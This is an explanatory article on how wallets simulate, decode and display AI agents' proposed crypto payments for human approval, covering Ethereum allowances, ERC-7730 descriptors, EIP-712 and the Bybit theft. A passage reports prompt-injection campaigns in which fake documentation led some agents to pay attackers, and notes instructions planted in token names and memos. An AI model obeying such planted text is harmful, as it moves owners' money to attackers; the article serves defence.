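# Wallet approval diffs and policy simulation for reviewing an AI agent's financial actions

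## How an agent's payment reaches a person for approval

An AI agent is software, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by calling other software. By late 2026, people could let agents buy goods by card, trade on exchanges and move cryptocurrency. A wrong trading signal transfers nothing by itself, as *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) points out, but a payment instruction or a wallet signature changes who owns or owes what.

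Many systems put a check between the agent's proposal and the payment. Software works out what the proposed action would do, then applies a set of written rules, the *policy*, to allow the action, refuse it or send it to a person, who approves or rejects it on a screen. An *approval diff* is a before-and-after list, shown on that screen, of what the action would change in balances, permissions or ownership. *Policy simulation* means running the rules on past, invented or live requests to see the results without enforcing them. Whether the check protects anyone depends on what the action will change, whether the owner's rules permit it, and whether a person can judge it from what the screen shows.

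Most of the technical work on these questions comes from cryptocurrency wallets, because software can compute the effects of a blockchain transaction before anyone sends it.

### Keys, accounts and transactions

A blockchain is a public record of accounts and balances that a network of computers keeps in agreement. An ordinary account on Ethereum, one of the most widely used blockchains, has a pair of keys. The private key is a secret number from which software derives the public key and the account's address. Nobody can derive the private key from the public one. *Ethereum accounts*, part of the network's introductory documentation, explains that the owner's funds stay on the public record and that the private key gives control over them. A *wallet* is the software or hardware that holds the keys.

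To make a payment, the wallet prepares a transaction containing the recipient, the amount, any data for the recipient, and a running number that stops anyone from submitting the same payment twice. The wallet then computes a signature from the transaction and the private key. Any computer on the network can confirm, without learning the key, that the signature came from its holder. The signature proves that the holder authorised the exact bytes of the transaction, but not that the holder understood them.

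Ethereum has a second kind of account, the contract, which is a program stored on the blockchain. A contract has no private key, and its code runs when a transaction reaches it. Some exchanges are contracts, and so are most tokens. USDC, a token meant to be worth one US dollar, is a contract that records how much each holder owns. ETH is Ethereum's own currency and needs no contract. A *smart-contract wallet* is a contract that holds a person's money. Its code can check every transaction and, for example, reject any payment that would exceed a daily limit.

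A transaction that uses a contract carries *calldata*, the encoded bytes that determine which function runs and with which values. *Transactions*, from the same documentation, works through a token transfer. The calldata starts with the four bytes a9059cbb, a short fingerprint of the function "transfer" and its argument types. The recipient's address follows, then the amount, 3b0559f4, which is 990,206,452 in decimal. The bytes contain neither the token's name nor a decimal point. The amount is about 990 tokens if the token uses six decimal places, as USDC does, but under ten if it uses eight. The fingerprint is also ambiguous because several known functions share it. People in the field call approving such data without reading it "blind signing".

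### Allowances

*ERC-20* (Vogelsteller and Buterin, 2015) defines the standard that most Ethereum tokens follow. Under it, a token owner can use "transfer" to send an amount to an address, or "approve" to let another address, the spender, withdraw tokens from the owner's account as often as it likes, up to a set total. This permission is called an *allowance*. An exchange contract typically needs one because the contract itself withdraws the tokens being sold during the trade.

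An allowance under the standard has no expiry date and lasts until the spender uses it up or the owner replaces it with a new amount. Many applications ask for an unlimited allowance, in practice the largest number the field can hold, so the user doesn't have to approve a new allowance before every later trade.

### Why the review has to come first

A signed transaction joins a pool of pending ones. A validator, one of the computers that run the network, adds it to a block of transactions, and the network later marks the block as finalised. According to *Transactions*, changing a finalised block would take an attack costing many billions of dollars. No bank or card company can step in to cancel the payment. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warns in *What To Know About Cryptocurrency* that a payer can usually get money back only if the recipient returns it, and that cryptocurrency typically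 lacks the dispute process of a credit card.

*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 works, contrasts a blockchain with an ordinary web service such as a weather feed, where a mistaken request does little harm and the program can try again. On a blockchain, the same mistake can cause a permanent loss, so a person's review of an agent's payment is most useful before the signature.

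### A swap of 1,000 USDC

Suppose a wallet holds 8,400 USDC and 1.200 ETH, and its owner tells an agent to swap 1,000 USDC for ETH. This example assumes a price of 2,500 dollars per ETH and ignores network fees. The agent proposes two actions. The first grants an unlimited USDC allowance to an exchange contract that currently has no allowance. The second swaps 1,000 USDC for 0.398 ETH through the exchange.

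If all goes as proposed, the wallet ends up with 7,400 USDC and 1.598 ETH. The 0.398 ETH it receives is worth 995 dollars, so the trade costs the owner five dollars, or half a percent, which is ordinary. The allowance matters more, because it would give the exchange contract a standing permission that the owner didn't ask for. The swap uses 1,000 USDC of the allowance, and afterwards the contract could still withdraw the remaining 7,400, along with any USDC that arrives later.

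A reviewer can't tell from the request alone whether that permission is dangerous. For *Proof-Gated Signing*, Ghosh (2026) built 260 test scenarios for software that guards agents' wallets. In one, an unlimited approval to a trusted exchange pool precedes a normal swap and does no harm, while in another, the approval sits unused until an attacker uses it to empty the account.

### From proposal to execution

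An agent's payment request passes through six stages: the agent proposes it, the wallet simulates it, the policy engine decides on it, a person may have to approve it, the key signs it and the network executes it. MetaMask makes a popular Ethereum wallet, and its *Architecture* describes such a path for another of its products, the Agent Wallet. Errors can enter at every stage, from different sources.

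An agent may get the task wrong even when no attacker is involved. *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, by a developer who writes as pashpashpash, describes an agent that meant to give a stranger about $300 worth of a token. It bought that amount and then checked its balance. After a session reset, it no longer remembered that the wallet already held a large gift of the same token, so it sent the whole balance of 52 million tokens, worth roughly $450,000. Smaller mistakes are more common. Coinbase, the US cryptocurrency exchange, found in its own tests that weaker models sometimes ordered the wrong product, such as ETH priced in dollars when the user wanted ETH priced in USDC.

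The agent may also have read hostile text. In *prompt injection*, an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read, and the model follows them as though the owner had given them. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two live campaigns that the security firm Zscaler found. In one, a fake documentation page for a programming library told coding agents to fix an error by buying a three-dollar licence key with cryptocurrency. Zscaler ran its own agent against the page with 26 different models, and four made the payment. The other campaign used a fake site that imitated a cryptocurrency portfolio tracker. Two models judged the site legitimate, but none did when they could compare it with the real one.

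Attackers can also put instructions in places other than web pages. *SoK* (2026), a review of the security of agents in commerce, lists token names, contract descriptions and transaction memos, and notes that a compromised tool can feed an agent false prices. Ghosh therefore assumes that an attacker who can influence what the agent reads may get it to propose any transaction, and puts the safeguard between the agent and the signing key.

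Next, in a step called *transaction simulation*, the wallet runs the proposed transaction on a copy of the current blockchain state, without sending it, and records the effects. For the swap, the simulation should show the two new balances and the new allowance. It uses the calldata, so a misled agent's description of the transaction doesn't affect the result. However, the result may no longer hold when the transaction executes, because a token's owner can raise its transfer fee after the simulation, or an exchange contract's administrator can replace the contract's code. Ghosh calls such a change between check and execution *state drift*.

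MetaMask also has Blockaid, a security company, scan the transaction for threats. MetaMask's documentation is inconsistent about what happens to malicious transactions. MetaMask says in one place that it rejects them automatically, but its *Trading modes* lists them among the transactions that wait for the owner's approval.

The *policy engine*, the software that applies the owner's rules, can apply them correctly and still let a dangerous request through. In MetaMask's recommended setting, Guard Mode, the rules are lists of permitted networks and addresses and a limit on the value that may leave the wallet in any 24 hours. If the exchange contract is on the list and the limit is above 1,000 dollars, the example request breaks no rule, and unless the threat scan flags it, the unlimited allowance can go through without anyone being asked to approve it. According to MetaMask's *Outflow policy*,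 the running total for this limit counts transfers, swaps and deposits, but it can be imprecise and leaves out signed messages such as those for Permit2, a system through which an owner can grant allowances by signature. In its own agent wallets, Circle, the company behind USDC, counts an approval at its full amount, so the unlimited allowance would exceed any cap and the wallet service would reject it.

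If the rules or the scan require a person's approval, MetaMask pauses the job, sends the owner an email link or a phone notification, and waits for an answer. Guard Mode requires approval for anything outside the lists and for raising the limit. Beast Mode drops the lists and the limit and requires approval only for transactions that the scan marks as malicious or risky. The owner can also make mistakes, such as approving a transaction when the screen omits the allowance, or approving one out of habit after many prompts that day.

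It also matters which software writes the approval request. Coinbase found that Claude, when connected to Coinbase's trading service, showed a preview in the chat and asked for confirmation, while ChatGPT placed the same kind of order in one turn. The model writes the chat preview itself, so if hostile instructions have misled the model, the preview may be misleading too. That is a good reason to have the wallet write the request, based on the simulation.

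Once a payment is approved, it is signed with the account's private key. The steps before signing assume that the agent cannot sign on its own. Algithami compares a private key to a bearer asset because whoever has it controls the account. An agent that can read the key can therefore skip the simulation, the policy check and the person's approval. MetaMask's standard setup keeps the key on a server inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a processor. Users can instead supply their own key and keep it on their own machine, but MetaMask still listed approval under policy rules as "coming soon" for that mode.

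Last, the network executes the transaction. While the transaction waits in the pool, other traders can usually see it and place orders ahead of it to move the price, so the swap might return less than 0.398 ETH. A simulation cannot prevent that, so the transaction itself or a smart-contract wallet has to contain a condition that cancels the trade if it would return too little.

### Agent wallets in late 2026

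The products on sale by then differed most in what happens when an agent wants to spend money. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, required a person to approve every payment. The user can review the items, the total and the card, then approves with a security check such as a face or fingerprint scan (*OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, letting AI agents pay for purchases*, 2026). The payment network supplies a token in place of the card number, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the card details.

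Other companies involve a person only for exceptions. MetaMask's Guard Mode works this way, and it includes cover for losses of up to 10,000 dollars a month on eligible transactions that pass its safety checks. Navoka, an invitation-only agent that Wirex (2026) announced on 12 November, also works this way. It has its own bank account, debit card and cryptocurrency wallet, separate from the user's, and payments outside the user's rules wait for approval.

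When Coinbase launched its Agentic Wallets in February, it said that agents were "stuck waiting for human approval at every financial decision point", according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents*. Those wallets relied on caps per session and per transaction. In June the company added Coinbase for Agents, which connects an agent to a customer's existing trading account. PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026) reports that Coinbase added limits per trade and per 24 hours on 11 November, with an automatic stop after a chosen percentage loss. Coinbase refuses an order that would exceed a limit instead of asking the customer to approve it, and orders have no cap if the customer sets no limits. The agent cannot withdraw funds from the account, except to pay approved data providers up to 5 USDC per payment. Circle also rejects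 anything that exceeds its limits, which default to 100 USDC a month.

The exchanges Gemini and OKX also let customers hand control to AI agents, according to The Block's *Coinbase for Agents sets up dedicated accounts for AI bots*. OpenAI expects its customers to eventually stop approving every purchase and instead delegate within limits on spending, product category or time.

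## Working out what a transaction will do

The computers that run Ethereum, called nodes, store every contract's code and every account's balance. A node can therefore execute a proposed transaction in advance, with the same program that executes real ones, and return the changes. This is how the wallet in the example calculates that 1,000 USDC will buy 0.398 ETH. The calldata can't supply that figure because it depends on the exchange's price at the time.

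### Running the transaction on a copy

The wallet starts with the unsigned transaction, which specifies the sender, the contract to call, any ETH to send, and the calldata. The wallet can simulate it without a signature because nothing will reach the blockchain. *eth Namespace*, part of the manual for Geth, one of the main node programs, describes two commands for doing this. The command eth_call executes one call and returns its result, while eth_simulateV1 can execute several in order, so that earlier calls affect later ones.

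The example needs eth_simulateV1. Simulated on its own, the swap would fail because the exchange contract has no allowance yet. If the node simulates the approval first, the swap succeeds.

The wallet also chooses which block's state the node starts from, normally the latest. It can override parts of that state, for instance by giving the account more ETH than it has or by changing the time. Developers use these overrides for testing, but in a user's preview they could show a result that the real transaction won't produce.

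The node then executes the calls on a temporary copy of the state. Software reads the balances and allowances before and after the calls and, if the wallet is a smart contract, also reads who controls it. The software calculates the value of the balance changes at market prices, and the node discards the copy.

For each asset, the balance change is the balance after the transaction minus the balance before it:

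change = after − before

A negative result means the asset leaves the account. viem, a programming library for Ethereum applications, has a function called *simulateCalls* that returns all three numbers for each asset. MetaMask documents a similar command for smart-contract wallets.

Many wallets buy the whole procedure as a service. Alchemy's *Asset Changes* describes one that takes an unsigned transaction and returns the transfers and approvals it would cause. Tenderly's *Transaction Preview* describes one that also estimates the network fee and, if the transaction would fail, gives a readable reason. Rabby, another Ethereum wallet, advises users not to force a transaction through after a "Simulation Failed" message, because it will probably fail on the blockchain too and they would still pay the fee.

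### The effects of the example swap

With USDC at one dollar, ETH at 2,500 dollars and no network fee, the full list for the two proposed actions is as follows.

| Item | Before | After | Change | Value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USDC balance | 8,400 | 7,400 | −1,000 | −$1,000 |
| ETH balance | 1.200 | 1.598 | +0.398 | +$995 |
| Exchange contract's USDC allowance | 0 | Unlimited | New permission | No market value |
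| Control of the account | Owner's key | Owner's key | None | None |

The holdings fall in value from 11,400 dollars to 11,395. The allowance field holds at most 2²⁵⁶ − 1, or about 10⁷¹ USDC, so the swap barely reduces the allowance and "unlimited" is still accurate.

The approval changes no balance, so if the wallet simulated it alone and listed only balance changes, the list would be empty. Software has to read the allowance separately, by querying the USDC contract before and after the simulated approval for the amount the exchange may withdraw.

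### Measured balances and reported events

Each Ethereum token keeps its own record of balances, so no central list shows everything an account owns. Software must therefore find out which tokens a transaction affects before it can measure the right balances. viem does this by running the calls once and looking for Transfer events. An event is a record that a contract writes to the transaction's log for outside software to read, and a standard token writes a Transfer event whenever tokens move. viem lists the tokens it finds this way, adds the address that each call goes to, and then measures the account's balance of every asset on the list. ETH has no contract to write events, but Geth can add equivalent log entries for ETH transfers.

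A contract's programmer decides what its events contain, and the network doesn't check them against the tokens that moved. Software that saves work by adding up the events instead of taking the measurement can therefore get the wrong total. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied forged events in *Phantom Events*. One victim was pNetwork, a bridge (a service that moves assets between blockchains). The attacker's contract called the bridge's genuine contract and wrote a counterfeit withdrawal event beside the genuine one. The bridge's software accepted both, and the loss was $4.3 million.

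Forged events can also mislead wallet users. In the "zero transfer" scam, an attacker creates an event that makes it look as if the victim sent tokens to an address resembling one they use. Wallets add the event to the payment history, and some victims later copy the address from there. Liu and colleagues cite reports of at least $27.36 million in losses among 28,414 people. The researchers also found six wallet flaws and reported them to the developers.

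A measured balance is better evidence than an event. An unrelated contract can write any number of events about USDC without changing the owner's balance in the USDC contract, which is what the owner can spend. But a token's balance comes from the token's own code, so a scammer who writes a token can make it return any figure. A measured balance is therefore strong evidence for ETH, whose balances the network itself keeps, and for tokens with well-known code, but it proves little for an unfamiliar token.

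MetaMask also measures changes in token balances. When a first simulation shows that a balance will change, the wallet simulates the transaction again and checks the balance before and after, as its developers explain in a 2024 bug report, *[BUG]: Simulations should handle minting NFTs*. They considered this more reliable than using the first run's logs, but it failed for newly created NFTs, tokens that each represent a single item. The NFT doesn't exist before the transaction, so the first balance check caused an error even when the transaction would have succeeded. Partly for this reason, simulations on users' devices had a double-digit percentage error rate, compared with about half a percent on MetaMask's server.

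Measuring balance changes also depends on finding the right assets. viem misses tokens whose balances change without a Transfer event involving the account, such as some that adjust every holder's balance automatically. It misses all ERC-1155 tokens because querying their balances requires a token ID as well as an address.

Geth's *Built-in tracers* describes a way to catch changes that leave no event. The prestate tracer's "diff" mode compares each modified account's stored data before and after the transaction. A new allowance appears there only as a number in a numbered storage slot, so software can't tell a person what changed without information about how the token's programmers arranged the storage.

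### Solana and Bitcoin

On Solana, another large blockchain, every transaction lists the accounts it uses, and token balances are stored in separate accounts. Solana's nodes have a built-in command, simulateTransaction, that returns the listed accounts' balances before and after the simulated transaction, both in tokens and in SOL, the network's currency. The wallet therefore doesn't need to search events for affected tokens.

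In an example from Solana's documentation, a user opens an account to hold a token. The payer's balance falls from 998,528,400 to 996,484,120 lamports (a lamport is a billionth of a SOL). Of the 2,044,280 lamports spent, 2,039,280 go into the new account as a deposit and 5,000 pay the fee. A preview that showed only token balances would not show this cost, because the new account's token balance is zero.

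The command needs no signature and uses finalised state by default. A wallet can ask for the newest state instead, which gives a fresher price for a swap, but the network may still drop the block that state comes from.

Bitcoin keeps no account balances. A holder owns separate coins, each an output of an earlier transaction, and a payment uses up whole coins and creates new ones. Suppose a wallet spends coins of 0.5 and 0.3 bitcoin, pays 0.6 to a shop and returns 0.1999 to itself. The remaining 0.0001 is the fee, and the wallet's holdings fall by 0.8 − 0.1999, or 0.6001 bitcoin. *Transaction Simulation*, by the multi-blockchain wallet maker SSP, explains that the company's software previews such payments without a node by adding up the selected coins and separating outside recipients from the change that returns to the sender.

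The arithmetic is correct only if the input amounts are. A Bitcoin transaction identifies the coins it spends but doesn't state their amounts, and an offline signing device can't look them up. Someone could give the device a false amount to hide an enormous fee. The signature format in bips.dev's *BIP 143* addresses this by including the amount in the data that the device signs. If the amount is false, the signature is invalid and the payment fails. In a 2020 message to the Bitcoin Development Mailinglist, a developer described this protection as a first attempt and a later format, BIP 341, as an improvement on it.

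### Trusting whoever runs the simulation

A Bitcoin wallet can do this calculation on the user's own device. An Ethereum simulation needs contract code and state that a phone or browser doesn't hold, so the wallet relies on a remote server. MetaMask says in *What are transaction simulations?* that it uses its own central server. Other wallets use outside services, which often get their data from a few large node operators such as Infura, Alchemy and QuickNode.

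*Trust minimized transaction simulation using state proofs*, a 2026 proposal on a forum for Ethereum researchers, explains that the user in such an arrangement must trust the node operator to supply the true state and execute the transaction correctly, and the simulation service to translate the result correctly. In its example, Bob's wallet shows a transfer of 50,000 USDC to a charity, but an attacker controls the simulation service, and the real calldata sends Bob's whole balance to the attacker. The preview matches what Bob expected, so he signs.

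Bob could have caught this fraud without a simulation, because the recipient of an ordinary token transfer is in the calldata. In SSP, the server simulates the transaction, and the user's signing device also decodes the bytes itself and warns the user if the server's version implies different recipients. The attacker would then have to compromise both the server and the device. The check is weaker for a swap, because decoding shows which function the transaction calls but not how much ETH will come back.

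Services can also fail to produce a preview. If SSP's server can't reach a node, it labels the preview "unavailable" and still lets the user sign. The company reasons that if a missing preview blocked payments, anyone who could knock out a node could freeze customers' funds. Fireblocks, which provides wallets to institutions, shows no estimate for event types its simulator doesn't support, and approval can still go ahead. Both choices let payments continue, but a reviewer has to understand that the absence of a warning may mean the transaction wasn't fully checked.

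### Checking the state with proofs

The forum proposal would have the user's device execute the transaction itself, using data it has checked. The device checks the data against the *state root*, a short number in every block that serves as a fingerprint of all accounts. Ethereum arranges the accounts in a tree and computes a fingerprint at each branching point from the fingerprints below it, up to the root. To prove one account's balance, a node sends the device the data stored along the path from that account to the root. The device recomputes the fingerprints along the path and compares the last one with the state root. If anyone has altered the balance, the two won't match. Each contract has a similar tree for its own storage, which holds token balances and allowances.

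Ethereum's *EIP-1186* introduced eth_getProof, the command that supplies these proofs, so that phones and other small devices could check answers from sources they don't trust. The proposal uses the command in four steps.

1. **Discover the state.** The wallet asks a node to trace the transaction and list everything it will read. For the swap, this includes the owner's ETH balance, the code of both contracts, the USDC balances and allowance, and the figures from which the exchange calculates its price. The tracer supplies the values without proofs.
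2. **Agree on the root.** The wallet asks several independent nodes for the state root of the chosen block. If even one gives a different answer, the wallet rejects the simulation.
3. **Check the proofs.** The wallet requests a proof for each account and storage slot on the list and verifies it against the agreed root.
4. **Execute locally.** If every proof holds, the device runs the transaction on the verified data with revm, an open-source program that executes Ethereum contracts, and works out the effects itself.

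If a node operator made up a better price for the swap, the attempt would fail at the third step. Making up a result would also achieve nothing, because the device computes the result itself.

A reader on the forum asked why the wallet shouldn't run the simulation on several nodes and compare the results. The reply was that matching results wouldn't prove that any node had executed the transaction correctly. Node providers also often limit the tracing command to paying customers, which makes it hard to use on five or more independent nodes, whereas many public nodes offer eth_getProof. The proposal needs the tracing command only once, in the first step.

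The most serious gap is in that first step, as the proposal acknowledges. The wallet verifies that each value on the list is true but not that the list is complete. Suppose a malicious contract pays the user if a storage slot holds zero and takes everything if it holds one. A dishonest node could leave that slot off the list and prove all the other values correctly. If the local program treats the missing slot as zero, it will show the user being paid. The proposed fix, left for future work, is to check afterwards whether the execution read anything outside the verified list. A developer of Colibri, a rival system, suggested fetching and proving each value when the execution needs it.

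Requiring nodes to agree also has weaknesses. An attacker who controls every node the wallet consults can supply a false root, and a single offline node stops the simulation. According to the proposal, nodes in theory have no legitimate reason to disagree unless someone is targeting the user. That seems too strong for the newest blocks, since honest nodes can briefly hold different blocks at the same height. Starting from a slightly older block would avoid false alarms, but the preview would be less current.

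Colibri replaces the vote among nodes with validators' signatures. Corpus Core's *Account Proof* describes a chain of proofs from the account, through the state root, to a block that a committee of validators has signed. The attacker would then have to defeat those signatures, but the device still needs a trustworthy starting point and someone to supply the proofs.

### What a correct simulation can still miss

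Even a device that has checked all its data and executed the code correctly may predict the wrong result, because a contract can read the conditions under which it runs and act differently in a simulation. *WalletProbe* (Hu, He and Wang, 2025) tested 39 popular browser extensions for cryptocurrency users, ten of which simulated transactions. MetaMask and Rabby ran their simulations with the gas price, which is what the sender pays per unit of computation, set to zero. An attacker could write a contract that checks this price, sends the user 100 tokens if it is zero, and otherwise takes the user's assets. The preview would show the user receiving 100 tokens.

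Hu and colleagues searched contracts deployed between January and November 2024 and found 26 whose transfers or calls to other contracts depended on conditions of this kind. These contracts had been involved in an average of about 108 transactions each. After the researchers reported the problem, MetaMask and Rabby began hiding the preview for such transactions, as the other eight simulators already did. This removes the false reassurance, but it leaves users without a preview when a contract most deserves suspicion. MetaMask has since added an option that cancels a transaction if its real outcome doesn't match the simulated one.

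All ten simulators had a second weakness, which Hu and colleagues consider inherent. A simulator can't determine in advance which other transactions will execute first in the same block. *OMNIINTENT* (2026) describes a system that tries to estimate this form of state drift. It takes the pending transactions visible to nodes, sorts them by fee and fills a predicted next block. It then groups the transactions that could affect one another, makes randomised variants and simulates the user's transaction in each. If the transaction succeeds in most of them, the system executes it, and otherwise it warns the user. The prediction can't include orders that traders send privately to validators. Success is also a coarse measure, since a swap with no minimum return can succeed at a very bad price.

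Some contracts deliberately use randomness, for example to decide which item a buyer receives, so the preview may show a different item from the one the buyer gets. *Transaction simulation, the good, the bad & the ugly* (Persson, 2024), a talk based on two years of simulating users' transactions, lists randomness among the reasons a preview can differ from the outcome.

Converting balance changes to dollars adds another source of error. Tenderly multiplies them by current prices from CoinGecko, a website that collects market data. This works for USDC and ETH, but a new token may have no listed price, and if software counts it as zero, a large loss disappears from the dollar total. A listed price can also mislead because it applies to small trades. One agent gave a stranger tokens worth roughly $450,000 at the quoted price, but selling them all at once could have pushed the price down and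 brought in much less. For such assets, it is safer to show the number of tokens and mark the dollar value as unknown or approximate.

Finally, some requests contain no transaction to run. An allowance granted by a signed message, as with Permit2, takes effect only when someone submits the message to the blockchain, so a simulation at the moment of signing would show no change in balances or allowances. Software can instead simulate a later transaction that uses the permission. *eth_simulateV1*, a presentation by S1na, OlegJakuskin and colleagues on the Geth command described above, lists fake signing of permit messages among the command's features. The simulator replaces the function that checks signatures, so it can treat the message as signed. The result still depends on a guess about which transaction the spender will submit, and when.

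## Turning the effect into a screen a person can read

For the example swap, the wallet has to turn calldata bytes and a simulation result of numbers and addresses into text that the owner can judge. The decoded calldata shows what the transaction instructs the contracts to do, and the simulation shows what would happen if they did it now. The agent may add its own explanation. These texts can conflict, so the owner needs to know where each one came from.

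### What decoding and simulation each reveal

Suppose the swap's calldata sets a minimum return of 0.394 ETH, about one percent below the simulated 0.398. The first decoded action lets the exchange contract withdraw an unlimited amount of USDC. The second sends 1,000 USDC and requires at least the minimum return to be paid to a stated address before a stated time.

The decoded text doesn't include the 0.398 ETH that the owner can expect, and the simulation result doesn't include the minimum, which is what the owner agrees to accept. At 2,500 dollars per ETH, the minimum is worth 985 dollars, so the trade could cost 15 dollars instead of five and still go through.

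If hostile instructions led the agent to enter an attacker's address as the recipient of the ETH, the decoded text would contain one unfamiliar address among several long ones, which an owner could easily overlook. The simulation would show 1,000 USDC leaving the account and no ETH arriving.

A simulation can also make an ordinary transaction look alarming. Tokens sent through a bridge leave the first blockchain before they reach the second, so a preview of the first step alone may look like a total loss, as Inabinet points out in *Ethereum Foundation Introduces Clear Signing to End Blind Transaction Approvals*. Decoded text that identifies the transaction as a bridge transfer would explain where the tokens are going.

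Wallets often decode calldata with the contract's ABI, a list of its functions and their argument types. In *Blind Signing*, Collins (2026) gives two reasons why this isn't enough. A programmer can give a function any name, so a function called "deposit" may withdraw money. The ABI also gives an argument's type but not its meaning, so the number 1000000 could be one USDC, a date or a fee.

### How a descriptor works

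A *descriptor* is a file that supplies the missing meanings. *ERC-7730* (Castillo, Rein and colleagues, 2024) defines a common format for these files, so an application's developers can write one descriptor that many wallets can use. Its first example covers a token's "transfer" function.

The descriptor's "context" section lists the token's contract addresses on the Ethereum, Polygon and Arbitrum blockchains. Before using the descriptor, the wallet must check that the transaction goes to an address listed for its blockchain. This stops the wallet from showing the descriptor's text for a scammer's token at another address. A "metadata" section names the contract and its owner.

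The "display" section has an entry for each function. The example's entry is headed "transfer(address to,uint256 value)". The wallet removes the argument names, leaving "transfer(address,uint256)", and computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of that text. The hash's first four bytes, a9059cbb, match the start of the calldata. Other functions share these four bytes, but the wallet has already confirmed which contract it is dealing with.

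The entry then specifies how the wallet should format each field. "Value" is a token amount, and the token is the contract that receives the transaction. The wallet looks up that token's ticker and number of decimal places, so the raw number 990206452 becomes 990.206452 USDC. "To" is an address, which the wallet replaces with a name if it has a trusted source for one.

Finally, the entry has a fixed description, "Send", and a sentence template, "Send {value} to {to}". The wallet fills the template with the formatted values to produce a line such as "Send 100 USDT to cyberdrk.eth". If it can't fill in every value, it must discard the sentence, show "Send" and list the values separately, because a half-filled sentence could hide the amount or the recipient.

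If the descriptor doesn't cover a function, the wallet should show a message such as "Unknown function" with the raw values, and it must not use another function's text. If the wallet can't identify a token, it should show the unformatted number with an "Unknown token" warning.

Approvals need one more rule because an unlimited allowance is usually a 78-digit number. In the specification's general entry for "approve", the wallet shows "Unlimited" for any amount of 2²⁵⁵ or more. A version for USDT lowers the threshold to 2⁷² − 1, or about 4.7 quadrillion tokens. The lower threshold is safer because an attacker could otherwise ask for slightly less than 2²⁵⁵ and avoid the word "Unlimited".

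### What the one-line summary can leave out

When a request contains several actions, wallets can join the sentences describing them with "and". The example request would become "Approve Example Exchange to spend Unlimited USDC and Swap 1,000 USDC for at least 0.394 ETH". An owner can read that in a few seconds, and it includes the allowance.

The sentence doesn't include the recipient of the ETH. *Add clear signing to your protocol with ERC-7730*, a tutorial on Ethereum's website, uses the same kind of template for a swap and puts the recipient and the expiry time in separate fields. The specification lets a wallet show either the sentence or the fields, and only recommends offering both. If a wallet showed only the sentence, a swap that paid an attacker would look the same as one that paid the owner.

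Names inside the sentence can also mislead. Castillo and colleagues describe a token whose name contains the words "to vitalik.eth". When a wallet inserts that name into "Send {amount} to {recipient}", the false recipient appears before the real one. They also warn that a fake token contract can report "USDT" as its ticker. They recommend that wallets keep lists of well-known tokens and show full addresses beside names.

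Some calls don't fit the format. A developer on the standard's discussion page, *EIP-7730*, described a contract that makes a list of payments, some with the signer's money and some with money the contract already holds. Adding up every payment would overstate the cost, and showing only the first could understate it. The developer asked how a descriptor could show only the payments that the signer funds. The format is deliberately simple because hardware wallets, small devices that hold keys and have their own screens, can't run complex display programs. Sourcify, which publishes verified contract source code and helps develop the standard, estimates in its *Introduction to ERC-7730* that the format can handle "maybe 99%" of cases.

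### Typed messages

An owner can also grant an allowance by signing a message, as with Permit2. Wallets used to show such messages as a long string of characters. *EIP 712*, by Bloemen, Logvinov and Evans, sets out a format that keeps the message's structure, so a wallet can show each value beside its name. In its example, a "Mail" message has a sender called Cow, a recipient called Bob and the contents "Hello, Bob!"

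The message comes with a *domain*, which can include the application's name and version, the blockchain and the contract that will check the signature. The wallet computes one hash from the domain and another from the message and its types. It then joins them after two fixed bytes and hashes the result:

digest = keccak256(0x1901 ‖ domain hash ‖ message hash)

Here keccak256 is Ethereum's standard hash function and ‖ means "followed by". The wallet signs this digest with the key. Because the digest includes the domain, a signature for one application doesn't work in another that uses the same message structure. The same application may still accept a signature twice unless its programmers prevent that.

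EIP-712 messages name their values but don't explain them, so ERC-7730 descriptors cover these messages too. The wallet checks that the descriptor matches the message's types and domain. For Permit2, the specification's example requires the name "Permit2" and a particular contract address on Ethereum or Arbitrum.

Dates need particular care because a Permit2 message has both a deadline for using the signature and a separate expiry date for the allowance. Ekubo's *Review requests*, a guide to a wallet that accepts requests from agents, explains that showing only the signature's deadline can make a practically permanent allowance look as if it expires within the hour. One of the specification's sample templates has this fault. It reads "Approve {spender} to spend multiple tokens until {sigDeadline}", although the allowances' expiry dates are in separate fields.

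### The Bybit theft

EIP-712 was already in use when thieves took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, on 21 February 2025. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea. Bybit kept the money in a Safe smart-contract wallet that required at least three people to sign each transaction.

Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) describe in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* how the attackers compromised a Safe developer's computer and added code to the web page where signers reviewed transactions. Finance Magnates' *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds* dates the change to 19 February. The page worked normally for everyone except Bybit's signers. When one of them approved what looked like a routine transfer, the code sent a different transaction to the signer's wallet,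 then restored the original details on the page.

The substituted calldata began with a9059cbb and decoded as a "transfer" of zero tokens, but it went to the attackers' own contract. The message also set the "operation" field to 1, which meant a *delegatecall*, so the Safe wallet would run that contract's code with full power over the wallet's storage. The contract's "transfer" function replaced the stored address of the program that controlled the wallet with the address of the attackers' program, which then took the money.

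The signers' wallets received the altered message, so the evidence was available. Rivas and colleagues show that the original and altered requests would have looked much alike in MetaMask, with the important instructions in a field of unreadable bytes. EIP-712 labels that field "data" but doesn't decode the call inside it. The operation type, delegatecall, wasn't conclusive either, because Bybit had made a legitimate delegatecall in January. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, Bybit's chief executive, who signed last, said he hadn't checked the transaction on his Ledger hardware wallet.

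A descriptor could have made the substitution easier to notice. Collins tested a Safe transaction containing a deposit of one USDC into Aave, a lending service. With descriptors, his company's software identified the outer call as a Safe operation of type "Call" and the inner call as an Aave deposit. Bybit's signers, who expected a transfer, would have seen a different operation type and an inner call to a contract with no descriptor. They would still have had to read the device's screen and refuse to sign. Collins's output also gave the amount as "1000000", so a reader would have to work out that this meant one USDC.

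### The 2026 launch and current adoption

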